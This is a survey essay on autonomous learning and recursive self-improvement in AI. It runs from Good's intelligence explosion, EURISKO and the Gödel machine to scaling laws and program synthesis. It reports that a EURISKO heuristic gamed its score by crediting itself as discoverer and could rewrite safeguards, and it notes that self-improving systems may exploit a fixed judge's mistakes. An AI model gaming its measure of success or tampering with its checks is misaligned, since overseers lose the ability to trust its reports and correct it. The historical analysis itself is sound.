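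Each system can make up for the other's weaknesses. System A can't identify which data it needs and is poor at separating causes from coincidences. System B can test causes directly but needs an enormous number of attempts. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation, a world model in which to try out actions, and a curiosity reward for exploring whatever System A still predicts badly. System B can move and look around, which gives System A better data.

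DeepMind's MuZero learned its own models of Go and video games and used them to plan. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he knew of no system that did this, though he said there might be a counterexample. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is harder to refute with a game-playing system like MuZero.

In today's AI systems, engineers decide when each kind of learning happens. A language model spends a long phase learning to predict text (System A), then learns from rewards in a separate phase (System B). A toddler with a new toy constantly switches between poking at it, watching another child and listening to an adult. In the proposed design, System M does the switching. It monitors simple signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, without processing sights or sounds itself, and uses them to control which data goes where, whether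 each system learns or just acts, and when to replay memories. Something similar happens in sleep, when the brain blocks most input from the senses and most output to the muscles while learning continues.

Dupoux and colleagues concluded that current models lack three abilities that are widespread among animals:

- choosing their own training data
- switching between ways of learning
- sensing how well they are doing

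They acknowledged partial versions of these, such as reasoning models that learn when a question needs more thought, but considered them minor variations on a rigid system.

They propose to fix System M before the machine's life begins, as evolution does for animals, by simulating many lives and keeping the settings that work best. Each life provides only one data point, so the search could need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of learning steps. This is one reason they think machines that learn as autonomously and broadly as animals are "probably decades away". The paper reports no experiment with the full design, so the estimate rests on their judgment of how hard the problem is. It also concerns machines that learn everything this way, and a language model that chose some of its own training data could arrive much sooner.

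### Generating, selecting and keeping ideas

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes divided open-ended progress into three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. Evolution has all three, in mutation, survival and inheritance, and so does science.

Selecting good ideas can rely on new evidence from outside or on discernment, a sense of which ideas are good. Evolution uses only evidence, which works because it gets an extraordinary number of trials. Mathematicians managed for centuries with discernment and no proof checkers. Most research needs both, and Byrnes thinks discernment is the bottleneck, since scientists need it to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results. He pointed out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This matters for AI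 because law, military strategy and business have no clear test of which ideas are good, as chess does with checkmate.

Byrnes also raised an objection to his own view, that people have made little progress in exactly these fields. He said it was partly true but much too strong, and didn't argue the point in detail. This is a weak spot in his case, because if people also get stuck without outside checks, discernment may explain less of human progress than he thinks.

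He wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. A chatbot could often give a decent opinion on whether an idea was plausible, but its selection didn't accumulate. A model that spotted a bad idea during a conversation lost that insight when the conversation ended, while a person can give up a belief for good, and a new textbook leaves out failed theories. Training changes a model permanently, but he thought human knowledge still partly anchored it. He added that unreleased models might already be developing the full combination.

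### Byrnes's answer to Pope

Byrnes was partly answering Quintin Pope, who argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI will develop. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans overcame this limit because they could pass on ideas in bulk, and language models already receive human ideas in bulk from text. Pope therefore saw no reason to expect AI abilities to jump as suddenly as human abilities did. Byrnes replied that this argument covers how ideas arise and spread but leaves out how anyone selects and builds on them.

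Pope also had a simpler account of learning without human help, in which a system mainly has to be better at judging its outputs than at producing them. It can then produce many, score them and train on the best. Lee and colleagues relied on roughly this principle when they filtered a network's own answers by majority vote before training on them. If Pope is right, such learning needs no special ability, and existing networks can do it in any subject where they are better at judging answers than at producing them.

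Byrnes agreed that this was part of the explanation, but thought it missed that discernment can itself improve. People who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even with no proof checker to correct them. A system with a fixed judge can improve only until the judge can no longer tell which of its answers are better, and after that it may start learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge improves too, the system can improve further.

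Byrnes didn't explain how a judge improves without feedback on whether its judgments are correct. Mathematicians are also an imperfect example of this, because they check each other's arguments line by line and can test a conjecture on particular numbers. His case would be stronger with an example from a field that lacks such checks.

A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* saw little special in autonomous learning unless data was scarce. The same thread includes a thought experiment about someone who has a week to come up with a good AI experiment. One option is to spend the week reading AI papers in random order, at exactly one second per word. Pretraining is a bit like this, since the model can't skip familiar material, return to difficult passages or pause to process what it has read. In Dupoux and colleagues' design, System M would make those choices.

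### AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence

Two startups have raised more than $1 billion each to pursue these ideas, according to Transformer. LeCun's AMI Labs, which has no plans yet to earn revenue, is working on world models that predict the results of actions. It hopes they will also work outside the physical world, for example by predicting the result of each step in launching a product in a new market. Such models need a lot of data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Some startups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

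Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and started Ineffable Intelligence, which is relying on reinforcement learning without any imitation of human data. Language model developers use reinforcement learning to refine what a model learned from text, but Silver wants it to produce the intelligence itself. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. What it learned about chess was no use for anything else, so he is counting on the learning method to work in other subjects. Silver and Sutton had themselves written that such systems never progressed from games with exact rules to open-ended problems where it is unclear what to reward.

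## The view that a machine must be able to rewrite its own learning method

Silver and LeCun both want people to design the learning method and the machine to apply it. Other researchers think a machine can't get far beyond its designers until it can also change how it learns. They proposed this decades before neural networks could write sentences, but they agreed more on the goal than on what had to be invented first. Some thought it was a theory of how minds work, and others thought a good enough search procedure would be sufficient.

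### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

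The step from the definition to the better machine is sound, but the explosion needs a further assumption, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Let $I$ be a machine's ability and suppose it improves itself at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{r},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $r$ measures how much extra ability helps, after allowing for the growing difficulty. If $r$ is 1, ability grows like money at compound interest. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is an explosion. If $r$ is below 1, the machine does improve itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which takes a high $r$ for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known defender of the idea, began a 2013 report from Good's paragraph, and there Yudkowsky still presented the growth of self-improving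 systems as an open problem.

Good also said that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons hold memories and meanings. Good (1962) had already suspected that programming alone might not be enough and that a machine might need something like the brain's structure.

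Good didn't think designers had to understand everything, though. If they got the network's parameters right and connected it properly to its senses and limbs, it would learn what words mean from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Designers would find the right parameters by theory, guesswork and experiment. After that, machines would design their successors, using principles that Good declined to guess.

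### EURISKO and why it stalled

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko, the most famous early program that tried to improve its own methods. His earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Under one of them, if some examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM made the overlap a new concept. AM reached the prime numbers this way. Then it stalled, apparently because it couldn't find good new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, according to Lenat and Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

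Lenat's answer, described in *EURISKO* (1983), was to let the program study heuristics as it studied sets or numbers. The program stored each heuristic as a record with many short entries, including its conditions, its actions and a score for how useful it had been. Because it represented heuristics the same way as numbers or spaceships, it could apply heuristics to other heuristics.

In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so one of EURISKO's rules triggered an attempt to make it more general. Another rule then changed an "and" in H12's conditions to "or". The new version was supposed to be relevant more often but never was. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tried these rules and kept the ones that worked.

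EURISKO's best result came in a naval war game with over a hundred pages of rules, in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants in the 1981 American tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO had found through simulated battles that 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons worked better. It won, and after the organisers changed the rules it won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat had never played the game, but he checked the program's work after about every 12 hours of running, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

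The game suited EURISKO because a simulator could determine which fleet was better and few people had explored the possible designs. The program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. When it changed the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced bugs.

One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could alter any of the program's code, they could also alter any safeguard against this. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code out of their reach. A machine that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite its measure of success, and Lenat's fix worked only by limiting the program's ability to modify itself, which was the point of the project.

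In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic. He thought AM had worked because mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, the programming language it used, so small changes to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics were more than a page long in Lisp, and changing them produced nonsense. Splitting them into pieces of about three lines helped a lot. But he later concluded that both programs had failed as systems that could keep making discoveries. They did well until they had used up what he had put in.

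Ken Haase of MIT, who rebuilt parts of both programs, gave a more precise explanation for AM in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argued that a program can keep discovering only if it can put its new concepts through the same process that produced them. Otherwise it can reach only a limited number of combinations of the ideas it started with.

AM's step from lists to numbers shows how this can go wrong. One heuristic replaced every item in a list with the same mark, so any list of five things became five marks. Lenat recognised these lists of marks as numbers and gave them that name. But the marks had no inner structure for the heuristic to work on, so AM never used the heuristic again.

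Lenat drew a different lesson. He and Edward Feigenbaum argued that general methods alone don't narrow a search enough. Lenat (1995) wrote that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a machine needs a large stock of knowledge before it can learn much. His next project, Cyc, therefore began by having people write roughly a million facts and rules by hand. On this view, people have to supply a machine with knowledge before it can improve itself.

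### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has worked on self-improving programs since his 1987 diploma thesis, which proposed using evolution to improve programs, then to improve the programs that change programs, and so on. In the 1990s he and his colleagues tested learners that could modify their own way of learning and that periodically undid any changes that hadn't led to faster reward. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) instead required proof that a change would be useful.

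A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, which could be any existing learning method. Beside it runs a second program that searches for proofs. The machine also holds a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment and its utility function, the formal statement of its goal. Typically this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

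$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $t$ is the present time, $T$ is the end of its life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The proof searcher writes candidate replacements for the machine's code and tries to prove that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The machine runs the replacement only when it finds such a proof. The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher. It can even change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one.

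Suppose the searcher finds a way to run one of its own subroutines twice as fast. It only has to prove that the time saved will outweigh the time the change takes, which could be a short proof. It doesn't have to work out the expected reward with or without the change.

Schmidhuber showed that such a switch is optimal, meaning that it is best by the given utility function compared with what the original searcher would have gone on to find. The machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every replacement the searcher might find later, so the proof rules out taking a small gain when waiting would be better. The result depends on the axioms being consistent, and if they describe the world wrongly, a proof from them guarantees nothing about real rewards.

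The machine must also pass up any improvement it can't prove useful. This limit comes partly from a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that if nobody can prove a change is useful, people can't do much with it either.

That reply is weak, because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after testing them. Zarechnev, for example, needed only trial runs to show that his training schedule for tiny adders worked. A Gödel machine can also use test results, since it can record what it observes as a theorem. But it needs axioms that connect those results to its future reward, and nobody knows how to write them for a large network in the real world.

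The search is also extremely slow. The machine tries programs that write proofs and gives less time to longer ones. In the simplest case, with two possible instructions, a program's share of the time halves with each instruction added, so a 100-instruction program gets about one part in $10^{30}$. Schmidhuber proved that the total time is at most a constant multiple of what the fastest such program would need, but for a program of that length the constant is around $10^{30}$. The machine could later speed up its search, but it would have to find the first proof using the original search.

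In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he described the design as in a sense a formal version of Good's remarks. Chen and colleagues count both as theoretical work done decades before any system could plausibly attempt recursive self-improvement. Later working systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept the name but went back to judging changes by tests.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the number of insights

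Schmidhuber's design needs no theory of intelligence, but Yudkowsky (2002) thought that nobody could build a general intelligence without one. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he argued that a mind consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body, which stops working without a heart. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. Knowing that brains consist of neurons isn't enough to build a mind, he wrote, just as knowing that bicycles consist of atoms isn't enough to build a bicycle.

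His case for self-improvement began with evolution, which can't plan ahead. If five parts of the eye each depended on a separate gene that only 20% of a population had, just one individual in 3,125 would have all five parts. Evolution therefore has to add parts one at a time, each useful as soon as it appears. In his account, general intelligence came late in human evolution, and the older parts of the mind haven't had time to adapt to it. A designer could plan all the parts together and begin with a crude but complete mind. That mind would then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

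Yudkowsky also interpreted EURISKO's history differently from Lenat. He thought its self-modifying heuristics were a good idea that the field had dropped, because researchers treated the program as a failed theory of intelligence instead of a useful part. He guessed that its closed source code and complicated design had also put people off.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky argued that a small project with the right insights into designing a mind might build an AI that improved itself so fast that nobody else could catch up. People often sum this up as a belief in a few deep insights, which is fair if "a few" means few compared with everything an economy knows. But he had already rejected the idea of a single key to intelligence.

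In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

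Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen a modern computer in advance. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually build up among a large community of makers and users. In his view, a small group can't produce them alone, and others can copy much of what it finds. Hanson also defended Lenat's Cyc in the debate, which fits his view that an intelligent machine mostly needs a great deal of knowledge.

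Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools improved but the brains that designed them did not. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer, and he thought the closest precedent was the rise of human brains. He thought human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not in large part because of differences in how quickly each system's output fed back into its own improvement.

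Much of the disagreement is about how much each insight improves a system's ability to find the next. If each insight doubled that ability, 20 of them would multiply it by about a million, whereas 20 that each added 1% would raise it by about 22%. Hanson listed dependence on a few crucial design choices among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed with the list. So they accepted the same mechanism but disagreed about how much of intelligence works that way. Engelbart's team is good evidence about better tools but much weaker evidence about machines that redesign themselves, and in 2008 neither side had an example of such a machine.

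### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune proposed in 2019 that researchers should leave most of the design of AI to search. In what he called the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and trust that someone will later work out how to fit them together. His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, a program that learns how to produce a general AI. He pointed out that learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning. In computer vision, for example, features that networks learned had replaced those that engineers designed. He expected learned solutions to replace hand-made network designs and training methods too.

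His programme has what he called three pillars:

- **Architecture.** An outer program tries different ways of connecting a network's parts, trains each candidate and keeps the best.
- **Learning algorithm.** The outer program also searches for the rule by which the network learns, which makes this meta-learning. One version trains a recurrent network on many related tasks until the changes in its activity are enough to learn a new one, with its weights fixed.
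- **Training environments.** The program creates the tasks too, and keeps making new ones as its networks improve.

Clune's example of the third pillar was POET, a system he and his colleagues had built in which simulated two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses. POET altered the courses to make new ones and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for its walkers. It also moved walkers between courses, because what a walker learned on one sometimes helped on another. The walkers eventually crossed some courses that they could not learn to cross through ordinary training on the same course.

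Clune's best argument was that evolution had already produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet. An outer search takes a lot of computation because testing one candidate learning rule can mean training a whole network. Dupoux and colleagues' plan for System M has the same difficulty. Clune hoped that designers could skip much of what evolution had to do, and said that either approach might produce general AI first.

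His design gives the machine less freedom than Schmidhuber's. In the basic version, people write the outer search, which stays fixed while the networks inside it improve. The design becomes recursive only if those networks also start to improve the search.

### What people would have to understand first

Good and Yudkowsky both thought people had to understand something about minds before self-improvement could start. Good asked only for enough brain theory to set up a network that could learn the rest. Yudkowsky asked for much more, a working account of the mind's parts and how they fit together. Hanson, and Lenat in his later work, thought the larger need was knowledge about the world, which no theory of minds would supply.

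Schmidhuber's and Clune's proposals rely only on search, but a search needs a target. As Chen and colleagues point out, "better" always depends on some evaluator. Schmidhuber's machine gets its target from a utility function and axioms that people must write in advance, while Clune's proposal gets its target from the environments. The environments can change as the networks improve, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth creating. POET could use a simple rule because it is easy to measure how far a walker gets, but no such rule is available for choosing worthwhile problems in science.

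None of these proposals required giving up neural networks. Good expected to start with one, Schmidhuber's machine could use one as its first program, and Clune kept them throughout. The Gödel machine and Clune's programme leave open how much of the current learning method a successful search would replace.

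## The view that existing methods are enough at larger scale

Clune was willing to leave the design of AI to a search, but he still expected the search to find something new. Others think that gradient descent on large networks will be enough, given more computation and data. They tend to conflate three arguments, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. The first is that scaling has repeatedly beaten cleverer designs. The second is that training a network is already a search for programs, so no separate search is needed. The third is that a method may be missing, but AI systems will find it themselves.

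### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation work best in the long run. He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as the main way to improve a system. This helps at first but later holds the system back.

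Sutton cited chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Like Clune, Sutton also cited the move to learned features in computer vision. He thought that only search and learning could use unlimited computation, and that designers should build in nothing else.

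He picked prominent successes and did not count the general methods that failed no matter how much computation they used. His vision example is also mixed because, as he noted, the winning networks still had convolutions, which build in the assumption that the same feature can appear anywhere in an image. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) objected that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. They attributed the breakthroughs to more efficient search, for example by learning to estimate how good a position is.

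The essay is also a poor argument for language models in particular. Sutton wanted machines "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but pretraining on human text gives a network much of what people have discovered. His later criticism of language models is consistent with this.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the general trend into a formula. They trained transformers of many sizes and found that, with enough data, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ like this:

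$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{L(2N)}{L(N)} = 2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95.$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the network cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever its starting size. The exponent for computation is about 0.05, so halving the loss takes about $2^{20}$, or a million, times as much computation. The pattern held across six orders of magnitude in $N$, and the network's shape made little difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the slope can vary between experiments, so a scaling law describes a range of data and is not a universal theorem.

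Kaplan and colleagues gave the first advice on how to scale, which was to spend most extra computation on bigger networks and relatively little on more text. This turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same computation and four times as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early part of training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much computation, depending on the size of the model.

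Chinchilla's rule also makes text a bottleneck. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a thousandfold increase requires about 32 times as much text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and it could learn in context, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they simply train larger and larger networks. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, although each part can then be scaled up.

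He used addition to explain why size might matter. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method would take up, so on a small dataset memorising is the easier solution. It can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data the most compact way to predict them all is to add.

Gwern also argued that better prediction eventually requires understanding. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Knowing how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and a program that needs about 2 starts to write sentences that make sense. People need about 0.7. Getting "he" or "she" right for someone called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, so the gains left near the human level come mostly from understanding things like causes, motives and the thread of an argument.

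This shows that a network with a low enough loss would have to be very capable, but not that training will produce such a network. Gwern raised the same doubt, since learning the subtle parts might take more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He concluded that GPT-3 had largely resolved these worries.

Gwern overestimated how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He compared 3.3 for GPT-2 with his estimate of 1.73 for GPT-3 and concluded that the loss had nearly halved. But the GPT-2 figure was in bits, and the formula he used for GPT-3 gives natural-logarithm units. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. At these losses, GPT-2 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 10%, and GPT-3 about 18%. He forecast a loss of 1.24, or about 29%, for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's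 computation.

The correction helps his case, because it means a smaller gain in prediction brought the new abilities. It also shows how loosely loss and ability are connected. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what abilities the next drop in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. According to the sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, enthusiasts reason that more computation and data will keep lowering the loss and that this takes no new ideas, so someone will do it. Its author thought language models might one day be parts of a general AI, which is much less than Gwern expected.

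### Prosaic AGI and what counts as a new method

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a more cautious claim in 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do what people do, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought this had a more than 10% chance of happening. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data can do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. He also guessed that someone who had to describe a concrete route to AGI in 1990 could easily have given the same family of methods a 10–20% chance. He wanted safety researchers to prepare for prosaic AGI even if it was unlikely.

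The main objection to the historical argument is that scaling has depended on new methods all along. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year, and a little under half of it, counted in doublings, comes from better algorithms. Over the past year, later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have also begun to match or overtake pretraining on human text in the computation they use. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods are still not enough for human-level AI. They list continual learning, longer memory and reliable decision-making among the missing abilities.

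This is a serious problem for Gwern's strong hypothesis if the hypothesis means that developers need only make networks bigger. It is a much smaller problem for Christiano's claim, because reinforcement learning is decades old and in 2016 he already thought it the most likely way to train a prosaic AGI beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in efficiency to many small changes, and class the missing pieces as extensions of today's approach. But if every extension counts as scaling, it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

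### Solomonoff induction

Gwern's story about addition assumes that training favours compact solutions. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that has this preference built in. It sees a string of 0s and 1s, $x$, and has to predict the next digit. It considers every possible program, keeps those whose output begins with $x$, and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits:

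$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ reproduces } x} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad P(\text{next digit is } 1) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

Suppose the string so far is 010101. One program repeats "01" forever and takes, say, 20 bits. Another prints 010101 and then only 1s, and takes 30 bits. The shorter program gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give a 99.9% probability that the next digit is 0.

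Such a predictor, a weighted mixture of programs, does nearly as well as any rival program because the rival is itself in the mixture. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the proof. If the rival has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the string gets.

Nobody can run the ideal predictor, though, because some programs go on forever without printing another digit, and no general test can identify them all in advance. Sterkenburg also gives a deeper reason, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor at each step and print whichever digit it assigns a lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor will never learn the pattern in the resulting string. So every learner that works in practice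 fails on some patterns that another program could predict.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Chollet wants designers to add program search to neural networks. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman proposed that training already does something like it. He suggested that gradient descent finds simple programs that explain the data, as Solomonoff's predictor would, but with a feasible amount of computation. Furman did not claim the idea as his own and said it was widespread at the leading AI companies. He quoted an exchange in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the researcher Dan Selsam why learning from unlabelled data works. Selsam answered "Compression" and went on to talk about Solomonoff induction.

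Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. For example, an image network can detect a car by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. He compared an untrained network to a blank programmable chip, and training to configuring that chip into a particular circuit.

Furman's argument from theory starts with the number of neurons a network needs. For an arbitrary function, that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a one-megapixel image has about a million inputs. Real networks manage with far fewer neurons, so the functions people care about must have some special structure. Furman suggests that they break down into steps. If a circuit of simple logic gates can compute something efficiently, then a network of manageable size can represent it too. Deep networks can also compactly represent some functions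 that would require exponentially many neurons in a shallow network, and these tend to be functions that proceed step by step.

All this shows that networks can represent programs, but not that gradient descent finds them. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, whose weights were set by hand, left the same question open. Furman acknowledged this gap. The evidence doesn't establish that networks always learn such programs, or that training consistently prefers simple ones. Nobody knows why making small adjustments to continuous weights should produce the same result as searching through discrete programs. Clear cases of networks learning programs, such as the small network that learned modular addition, are very rare.

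To explain why most networks look messy inside, he used the example of the chip in an old games console. Neuroscientists who could only probe and disable single transistors would fail to understand the chip, even though it runs programs. The example is a fair reason not to treat messiness as evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't make messiness evidence for it.

Neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction but don't share its guarantee. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantee comes from including every computable rival in the mixture, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. No trained network includes every rival. Training can also miss short programs that Solomonoff's predictor would give a large weight. The school method of multiplication is one such program, and ordinary training never found it in Bai and colleagues' experiment with four-digit multiplication.

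Genewein and colleagues present pretraining on internet text as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, and they see no proven limit to that improvement. They also call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". One of them, Marcus Hutter, extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. Even in their theory, the system needs a way to plan as well as predict.

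### The bypass argument

The bypass argument is that if scaling makes networks good at AI research, they can look for missing methods themselves, so people needn't find them first. Continual learning, for example, may need a method nobody has invented. The argument doesn't depend on the historical record or on Solomonoff. It is Good's intelligence explosion starting from today's networks.

AI companies have built plans around something close to this view. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter article from early 2026, OpenAI aimed to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years. The article also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a single company finds efficiency gains of about 400% a year with human researchers. Genewein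 and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat AI that improves AI as one of four routes beyond human-level systems. They say weak versions of this are arguably already happening, for example when AI helps design chips or write research code.

Automated researchers could speed up existing work without finding anything new. The newsletter's example is a company with 1,000 researchers, 800 looking for small improvements to current methods and 200 looking for new ones. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as many improvements, the yearly gain would rise from 400% to 4,000%. The author thought this unlikely and also considered a doubling, a 20% increase, and no increase. The bypass argument depends on the search for new methods, which the author thought was the work models did worst. In the author's view, models wrote code well but often failed completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses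 and research plans.

The argument that networks will invent the missing method risks assuming the ability in dispute, because they may not yet be able to work out new ideas on their own. This objection has become weaker, though. Genewein and colleagues point to AI systems that have discovered new algorithms, including faster ones for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Such systems can find methods that people had missed, at least where a program can check whether the answer is right.

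It is harder to judge whether a new learning method is better, because that takes training runs. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall because reliable evaluation may not grow as fast as the systems do. Tests of AI systems as researchers are directly relevant to this concern.

The answer also depends on which ability is missing. A model with fixed weights might still write the code for continual learning, much as a forgetful person can design a good filing system. But if networks lack what Byrnes calls discernment, they will be bad at choosing which ideas to test, including ideas for giving them discernment. They could partly make up for this by trying far more ideas, as evolution did. But each serious trial of a large network takes a lot of computation, and Genewein and colleagues expect the experiments to get larger as the systems improve.

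## Do trained networks contain algorithms or stored patterns?

Gwern's story about addition and Furman's hypothesis both assume that training can turn examples into a general procedure. Researchers have tested this by giving trained networks inputs much longer or stranger than their training examples, and by tracing what the weights compute. They have done both for arithmetic, and the results depend heavily on the task and on how the network was trained.

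### Networks built to learn procedures

In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google designed several networks to learn algorithms. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka gave a network a separate memory, a table of 128 rows of 20 numbers each. They did this partly to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that networks could not attach a value to a variable. A row of the table can act as a variable because it can hold any value.

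An ordinary computer reads one row at a time, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads a blend of all the rows,

$$r = \sum_i w(i)\,M(i),$$

where $M(i)$ is row $i$ and the weights $w(i)$ add up to 1. Training can shift these weights gradually, and when nearly all the weight falls on one row, the network reads almost exactly that row.

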